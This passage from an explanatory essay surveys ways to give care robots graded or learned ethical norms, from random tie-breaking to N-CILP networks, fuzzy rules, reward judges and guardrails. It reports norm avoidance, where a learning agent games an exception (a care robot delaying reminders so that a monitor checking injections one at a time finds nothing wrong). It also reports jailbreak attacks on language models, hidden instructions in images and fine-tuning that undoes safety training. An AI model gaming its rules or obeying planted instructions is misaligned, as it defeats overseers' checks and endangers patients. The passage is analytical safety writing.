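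On the road, people might never notice the same bias, because such crashes are so rare. Goodall worries that a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own passengers inside a neural network, where only long-term crash trends would reveal it. A biased random draw would be similarly hard to detect from crashes, but much easier to find by inspecting the code.

### How long it takes to recognise a tie

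Before a robot can choose at random, it has to decide that the case calls for a coin toss. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) explains why even that decision may take too long. The name comes from an old puzzle, linked with the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, about a donkey that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

Lamport, a computer scientist, turns the puzzle into a mathematical argument. One bale is at position 0, the other is at position 1, and the donkey starts at some point x between them. A(x) is the donkey's position after a fixed time, say a week. If it starts at 0 it stays there, so A(0) = 0, and likewise A(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that physical systems are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the start makes only a small change in the result. As x moves from 0 to 1, A(x) must therefore pass through all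 the values between 0 and 1. So for some starting points, the donkey has reached neither bale after a week. The same holds for any other length of time.

In general, nothing can be sure of making a discrete choice, such as left or right, within a fixed time if the choice depends on a continuously varying quantity. Lamport's more realistic example is a driver at a railway crossing without a gate. The driver will cross if they arrive long before the train and wait if they arrive after it. At some arrival times in between, the driver will hesitate and be on the track when the train comes, although either crossing promptly or waiting would have been safe.

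Most people's first suggestion, a rule for indecision such as "if you can't decide, stop", doesn't remove the problem. Lamport points out that the driver must then decide whether they are undecided, which is another discrete choice with its own borderline cases. "If it's a tie, toss a coin" has the same problem. A robot that treats scores within 0.1 of each other as tied no longer has trouble when the scores are equal, but it can have trouble when they differ by almost exactly 0.1.

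Random noise doesn't remove the problem either. It can push a donkey off the point of perfect balance, but it is just as likely to push another onto it. With noise, nobody can starve the donkey on purpose, but it can still starve by accident.

This problem is less serious for robots than it sounds. Once a computer has stored two scores as numbers, it can compare them in a fixed time, because its circuits hold each digit as a clear 0 or 1. The problem arises when the computer takes input from the outside world, for instance when it reads a signal just as the signal is changing. A circuit can then hover between 0 and 1, and different parts of the computer may read it as different values. Lamport thinks that some early computers probably failed once or twice a week for this reason. Engineers solved the problem by giving the circuit a little longer to settle. In a well-designed circuit, the chance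 that it is still between 0 and 1 shrinks exponentially with time, so a short extra wait makes this failure rarer than other kinds of breakdown.

A robot is more likely to lose time in its software. If it simulates each rescue repeatedly to find out which is more likely to succeed, it needs roughly 400 simulations of each to tell a 50% chance from a 60% chance with reasonable confidence, and about 40,000 to tell 50% from 51%. The closer the options are, the longer it takes to find out which is better and the less the answer matters. The robot's designers should therefore set a fixed time limit, after which it chooses at random among the options that still look close.

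In Lamport's other driving example, a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road must pass to the left or the right. At a constant speed, the car will hit the tree on some approaches. But the driver can slow down more the closer the car's path comes to the tree, and stop before reaching it. The driver may then sit there for some time, unable to choose, but won't crash. A robot that can safely wait can likewise take as long as it needs to decide whether two options are tied. The robot in the smoke-filled care home cannot wait, so it should make its random choice early, even if a few more seconds of measurement might have shown that one door was slightly better.

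## Learned counterparts of explicit norms

A random draw makes no use of experience. Over a year, patients may refuse a care robot hundreds of times, and nurses will approve of some of its responses and criticise others. Their judgments show how they weigh a patient's health against a refusal, even if none of them could state it as a rule. Engineers could train a network on those judgments and let the robot consult it when its written norms contradict each other or don't cover the situation.

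A learned counterpart of explicit norms can be called a "sub-symbolic shadow", though this is not an established term. It is sub-symbolic because it stores what it has learned in numerical weights, and a shadow because it should match the written norms wherever they give a clear answer. Where they don't, it must still rank the robot's possible actions.

### A shadow with two weights

A very small shadow for the refused medicine needs only two inputs, each between 0 and 1. One is how urgent the medicine is, and the other is how clear the refusal is:

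score for giving the medicine = 1 / (1 + e^−(3 × urgency − 2 × clarity))

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The score is 0.5 when urgency and clarity balance exactly, and the robot gives the medicine if the score is above 0.5.

| Case | Urgency | Clarity of refusal | 3 × urgency − 2 × clarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, hesitant refusal | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
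| Vitamin tablet, firm refusal | 0.2 | 0.9 | −1.2 | 0.23 |

The robot gives the insulin and leaves the tablet, which looks sensible. But with weights of 3 and 2, it also gives any medicine with an urgency above about 0.67, however clearly the patient refuses. A designer who chooses these weights adopts the rule "inject patients who clearly refuse", even if they would never write it.

If a designer picks the weights by hand, the formula is just a rule in numerical form, with no more authority than the designer has. Training the network to match the written norms does not give it the authority of those norms, because many different networks can match them. Suppose the norms cover only the easy cases. The robot must give the medicine if urgency is at least 0.8 and clarity at most 0.2, and must not give it if urgency is at most 0.2 and clarity at least 0.8. Weights of 3 and 2 always satisfy both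 norms, and so do weights of 3 and 5. For the hesitant refusal of insulin, the first pair gives a score of 0.77 and the second 0.35. Matching the written norms perfectly is therefore no evidence about what the network should do in cases they don't cover.

Engineers can instead train the network on people's verdicts about individual cases. A score of 0.77 is then an estimate that about 77% of those people would give the medicine, not that giving it has a 77% chance of being right. If 60% of the people always favour health and 40% always favour autonomy, the score is 0.6 and the robot sides with the majority every time. Such a majority vote may be an acceptable way to settle some disagreements, but its result depends on who took part.

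Each new verdict also affects cases that nobody discussed. Suppose a review panel decides that the robot should have respected the hesitant refusal. A standard training step changes each weight in proportion to the error and the input. With a step size of 1, the weights move from 3 and 2 to about 2.39 and 2.46, and the score for that case falls from 0.77 to 0.61. For another patient, whom the panel never considered, with urgency 0.6 and clarity 0.7, the score falls from 0.60 to 0.43. The robot now withholds a medicine it would have given that patient, a change the panel might welcome.

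### Turning a rulebook into a network

Normative Connectionist Inductive Learning and Logic Programming (N-CILP) builds a network from written rules and then trains it on examples. *Embedding Normative Reasoning into Neural Symbolic Systems* (Boella, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues) describes an early version. *Learning and Reasoning about Norms using Neural-Symbolic Systems* (Boella, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues, 2012) develops it further, and *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest account.

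The rules use input/output logic, in which a norm pairs a situation with what ought to be true in it. For example, a holiday cottage may have the rules "there must be no dog" and "if there is a dog, there must be a fence". In ordinary logic, every fact follows from itself. Input/output logic drops this principle, because the presence of a dog doesn't mean there ought to be one. If the input includes a dog and the output includes "no dog", someone has broken the rule.

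A neural network also keeps its inputs and outputs apart, so the translation is fairly direct:

1. Split the rules until each has a list of conditions joined by "and", and a single obligation. "If the patient falls or the alarm sounds, call a nurse" becomes two rules.
2. Write each priority into the weaker rule as an exception.
3. Create an input unit for each condition, a hidden unit for each rule and an output unit for each obligation. "Give the medicine" and "don't give the medicine" have separate outputs.
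4. Connect conditions to their rules with positive weights and exceptions with negative weights. Then connect each rule to its obligation with a positive weight.
5. Set the thresholds so that a hidden unit switches on only if all its conditions hold and no exception does. An output switches on if at least one of its rules does.

Suppose a care robot must give medicine when a dose is due, but must not give it when the patient refuses. If the second rule has priority, the first becomes "give the medicine when a dose is due, unless the patient has refused". With simplified weights of 1 and −1 and thresholds of 0.5, a due dose adds 1 to the first rule's input, which switches on "give". If the patient also refuses, the refusal adds −1, so the first rule's input is 0 and it stays off. The second rule receives 1 and switches on "don't give".

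Without the priority, both outputs switch on. The network has copied the contradiction along with the rules.

Permissions have no output of their own, because N-CILP treats anything that no rule forbids as permitted. A permission only adds exceptions to the prohibition it overrides. This can give the wrong result when the permission has several conditions. In football, players must not use their hands, but the goalkeeper may do so inside their own penalty area. The published definition adds one exception for being the goalkeeper and another for being inside the area, and either is enough to cancel the ban. Taken literally, it would let every defender in the area handle the ball. Two bans would fix this, one for everyone except the goalkeeper and one for everyone outside their own area. The problem doesn't appear in the papers' worked translations, because each overriding rule there adds only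 one condition.

Besold and colleagues prove that the translated network gives the same answers as the rules. Training then changes the network's weights. In backpropagation, the usual method, engineers repeatedly show the network a situation together with the correct obligations, measure the error and adjust every weight slightly to reduce it. The proof covers only the weights that the translation sets, so it guarantees nothing about the trained network. Engineers could extract new rules from the trained network and inspect them. Earlier researchers had proposed a method for this, but the N-CILP papers don't apply it.

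### Football rules as a test

The researchers tested N-CILP on simplified rules from RoboCup, a football competition for robots. They used two-player teams and added instructions from a coach, such as to pass the ball when an opponent approaches. The coach can change these instructions during a match, so a robot that learns from examples might adapt without a programmer rewriting its rules.

They scored the network in two ways, by the share of situations in which it got every output right and by the share of individual outputs it got right. The first measure is much stricter. If a network with 16 outputs gets one output wrong across two situations, it scores 50% on the first and 97% on the second.

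In the first experiment, one network started with 20 rules built in and another started with random weights. Both then trained on examples of the remaining rules, and the second also had to learn the original 20 from examples.

| Network | Every output right | Individual outputs right |
|---|---|---|
| Built from 20 rules | 5.38% | 49.19% |
| Random starting weights | 5.13% | 45.25% |

The built-in rules helped only slightly, and both networks got about 19 situations in 20 at least partly wrong. The researchers then built more of the rules into the network before training. Its scores stayed low at first, then rose to as much as 91.18% for whole situations and 98.01% for individual outputs. But in the final run, the network contained every rule before training, and Besold and colleagues attribute its score to the training data. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the network can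 store rules than that it can learn missing ones.

The most relevant test covered what a robot should do once it can no longer obey a norm. Its rules were that a player must never hit an opponent, but must minimise the impact if a collision is unavoidable. The researchers left out the priority between these rules, so the untrained network output both obligations. After training on examples, it output only the achievable one in 95% of test cases. In two similar tests, it succeeded in 93% and 87% of cases.

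This is close to what a shadow should do, because the network learned to settle a clash that its rules had left open. But although the researchers didn't have to write the priority down, they still had to decide it beforehand and put the right answer in the examples.

The rules also contain an unresolved conflict. A player with the ball must pass when an opponent approaches and must shoot when close to the goal. If both conditions hold, a perfect copy of the rules would require both a pass and a shot, and a test that compared the copy with the rules would count that output as correct.

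The abstract of the early N-CILP paper lists dilemmas among the problems the system can cope with, but the 2012 paper puts solving them outside its scope, and Besold and colleagues leave them to future work. N-CILP works out what a robot ought to do but doesn't choose an action. Each output has a strength before the system treats it as on or off, so a designer could have the robot follow the stronger of two conflicting outputs. But the papers don't test whether a stronger output corresponds to a more important obligation.

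### Graded norms that people can read

A designer can make norms graded without training a network. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the patient is distressed" can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. The paper applies fuzzy logic to the curtain rule, under which the robot keeps the curtains closed for an undressed patient unless the patient is highly distressed.

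The patient decides what counts as being dressed by giving each type of clothing a value. In the paper's example, a dress is worth 1, nightwear 0.8, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a shirt 0.4 and socks 0.1, and the patient needs a total of at least 0.8 to count as dressed. A shirt and trousers are enough, at 0.9. Only the highest value in each category counts, so extra pairs of socks add nothing.

The robot estimates distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. For a 40-year-old, a heart rate of 90 to 153 is medium and one above 180 is high, while a rate in between is partly each. Rules then link combinations of measurements to low, medium or high distress, with typical values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A rule is only as strong as its weakest condition, and the final score is an average weighted by strength:

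distress = sum of (typical value × strength) / sum of strengths

In the paper's example, the distress score is 0.635, above the threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even though the patient is undressed. If only medium and high distress contribute to the score, medium has 55% of the weight and high has 45%, so it is debatable whether this patient is highly distressed. With a threshold of 0.65, halfway between the typical values for medium and high distress, the curtains would have stayed closed.

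The main advantage of fuzzy norms over a trained network is that a patient or nurse could find that problem with a calculator. They could also object that a fever raises some of the same measurements as distress, so a patient with flu might find the curtains open while undressed. The disadvantage is that people have to supply all the numbers. Four measurements with three levels each give 81 combinations, and someone must assign a level of distress to every combination.

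In the method the paper presents as a way to resolve ethical dilemmas, a written rule already specifies that high distress outweighs privacy. Fuzzy logic helps the robot decide whether the distress is high enough for the exception to apply, but it doesn't determine which value should come first.

### Learning from a judge

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions, receives rewards and learns which actions bring the highest total. Designers can build norms into the rewards. Rémy Chaput and colleagues did this with symbolic judges, programs that check a learning agent's behaviour against explicit moral rules and turn their verdicts into rewards. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a thesis by Benoît Alcaraz, describes a related framework, AJAR, in which the judge checks whether an action respected a moral value, converts its verdict into a number and combines that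 with the reward for the task.

People can read the judge's rules even if they can't read what the robot learned from them. But the reward has to be higher for some imperfect options than for others. A learning robot rewarded only for full compliance would get no reward when norms conflict, whatever it did, much like the simulated vacuum cleaner in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*.

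Alcaraz avoids this by having the robot estimate expected violations separately from its reward and minimise them before considering anything else. By default, the method counts violations of all norms equally. A designer can weight or rank the norms, so the robot still relies on a person to decide which violation is worse.

A robot may also learn to get around its norms. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to people who adopted dogs during the Covid-19 lockdowns partly so that they could go outside. In one example from the thesis, a driverless tram may break the speed limit only if it is late. It earns more by carrying more passengers, so it waits at a stop until it is late and then speeds, which follows the exception as written but defeats its purpose.

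Suppose a care robot earns a reward for each injection it gives and may override a refusal only if the need is urgent. It could similarly learn to delay its first reminder until the need was urgent. Each injection would follow the rule, so a monitor that checked injections one at a time would find nothing wrong.

To prevent this, Alcaraz holds a robot responsible for cancelling a norm if another available action would have made the cancellation less likely. The most successful version of the method then considers the following, in order:

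1. It minimises expected violations.
2. It avoids acting against norms that it cancelled itself, unless it did so while properly pursuing another goal.
3. It reaches as many goals as possible.
4. It stays as close as possible to any norms that no longer apply.
5. It maximises its reward.

Alcaraz compared four methods in six simulated situations. Maximising reward alone gave the desired behaviour in one situation, a simple correction in four, a stronger correction in five and the full method in all six. These results are encouraging but don't show much about real robots, because each situation had only a few states and no uncertainty, and the desired behaviour followed the same criteria that the methods were designed to meet. Alcaraz accepts that people may disagree about one of the six situations. The method doesn't yet deal with robots that cooperate to cancel each other's norms.

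### Keeping written rules in charge

Calinescu and colleagues propose using written rules both to label the training data and to limit what the trained robot can do. For their home robot ALMI, the data would include falls where the user consents to an emergency call and falls where the user does not, each labelled according to the rules. Once the robot is in use, separate software called guardrails applies the same rules to its decisions and can block an action. If the law on consent changes, engineers can update the guardrails without fully retraining the robot.

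Where the rules are clear, this is probably the safest of these designs, since a mistake in the network can't override them. But the network gets its labels from the rules, so it has the same gaps. If two rules clash, an action that complies with one violates the other, and somebody has to choose its label. The paper also gives no measurements of how the training affects the robot's behaviour.

Keeping norms in two places also creates a maintenance problem. The researchers had corrected ALMI's rule on falls so that a user who doesn't respond would still get help. Their short description of the matching guardrail omits this correction, so the guardrail would block the call for help unless the user consented. A robot built with that guardrail would again leave an unconscious person on the floor. Similarly, if engineers update a guardrail but not the network, the network will keep choosing an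 action that the guardrail blocks. The robot may then do nothing unless it has a good second choice.

### Language models under conflicting norms

A large language model is one candidate for a shadow, because it has learned from far more human judgments than any care home could collect. Developers usually train such models to be helpful, honest and harmless by having people compare pairs of answers, then rewarding the model for the kind people prefer. Raphaël Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that this training produces only shallow dispositions. A model learns to respond well to requests like those in its training, but not to weigh one norm against another. When two norms conflict, its answer depends on which one the wording of the request makes more prominent.

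His evidence comes from attacks that set helpfulness against harmlessness, for example by describing a good cause that a refusal would damage. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 sometimes noted a safety concern while working out its answer, then gave the harmful answer anyway. OpenAI's o1 did better than the company's earlier GPT-4o on one test of such attacks but still failed against 28% of them. On another test, it did slightly worse than GPT-4o.

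Millière sets four requirements for real deliberation. The model must detect a conflict between norms, judge how much each norm matters in the situation, weigh them to settle the conflict, and act on the result. The last requirement matters because, as R1's behaviour shows, a sensible explanation doesn't guarantee a sensible action. An inspector who read only a robot's reasoning could therefore approve a robot that doesn't act on it.

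The attacks show that these models settled some conflicts badly. They are weaker evidence that the models cannot deliberate at all, because people can deliberate and still fall for similar tricks. Millière accepts that people are vulnerable, especially when tired or rushed, but argues that deliberation explains why they resist far more often. The tested models date from early 2025 or before. Developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones, so the failure rates are out of date.

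Millière sees promise in a method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. In OpenAI's early results, o1 produced fewer harmful answers and refused fewer legitimate requests. The method brings explicit norms back into the learned system, so people can at least check which ones the model considered.

Sensitivity to wording could be a problem for a robot even without an attacker. A patient's daughter might say "she always says no at first" or "she has the right to refuse", and the correct decision shouldn't depend on which phrase the robot hears. Engineers could describe the same conflict in many ways and check whether the robot's choice changes. They would also need to test how it responds to what it sees, since attackers can hide instructions in images that a model reads, and a care robot's camera might pick up instructions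 from a note on a bedside table.

Later training can also weaken learned norms. Millière cites research in which further training on a few harmful examples, or even on harmless ones, brought back behaviour that developers had trained a model to avoid. If a care home later trained its robot to fold towels, it would therefore have to retest how the robot responds to refusals.

### Does learning help where rules fail?

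The case for a shadow is that learned judgment helps exactly where rules fail, but rules fail for several reasons. Sometimes they depend on a vague word. Nobody can list every way of refusing an injection, and a network that has learned from many examples may recognise a turned head or a pushed-away hand more reliably than a written definition. A network can also help when people agree about a case but never wrote a rule for it, as with the unavoidable collision in the football tests. In both situations, the network can learn an answer from people's judgments.

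When people disagree about the answer, more examples only measure the disagreement more accurately. If nurses and patients give different verdicts on forced insulin, the network's verdicts will lean towards those of whichever group supplied more labels. A new case may also differ from the training examples in a way the network can't detect. The two-weight network has no input for whether the patient is competent, so it gives the same score to a confused patient and a lucid one. A written rule can leave out competence too, but a reader can see that it is missing. In a network with millions of weights, it is hard to find out whether competence affects the score.

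Bias can enter through the inputs as well as the labels. Suppose two patients are equally firm in refusing a medicine with an urgency of 0.55. The robot rates the first refusal at 0.9 for clarity, which gives a score of 0.46, and it respects the refusal. The second patient speaks softly after a stroke, so the robot rates that refusal at 0.7 for clarity. This gives a score of 0.56, and the robot gives the medicine.

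Having a robot copy good nurses would also be risky. Alcaraz points out that researchers usually collect data on norms from human behaviour. But people accept forced medication less from a robot than from a human, so a robot that copied human nurses perfectly might override more refusals than the public would accept from it.

How thoroughly engineers can check a learned counterpart depends mainly on its inputs. Besold and colleagues list 26 football rules that use 19 yes-or-no conditions, which give 524,288 combinations. A computer could run the trained network on every combination and report each case where it departs from the rules or requires two incompatible actions. A network that works directly from camera images has too many possible inputs to check them all, so engineers can only test a sample.

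Samples are least informative about rare conflicts. If a serious conflict comes up once in 10,000 interactions, 100,000 recorded interactions would give the network about ten examples to learn from. To show with 95% confidence that the network gets fewer than 1% of such conflicts wrong, engineers would need to test it on about 300 of them without a mistake, which would take around three million interactions. Simulation can supply more conflicts, but only of kinds that somebody has thought of, and a person still has to judge the right answer to each.

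Learning suits the conflict between passing and shooting quite well, because robots can play thousands of simulated matches, the score shows which choice works better, and a mistake only loses a goal. It suits a competent patient's refusal of insulin less well, because there are few examples, no score shows who was right, and a single mistake can injure or kill someone.
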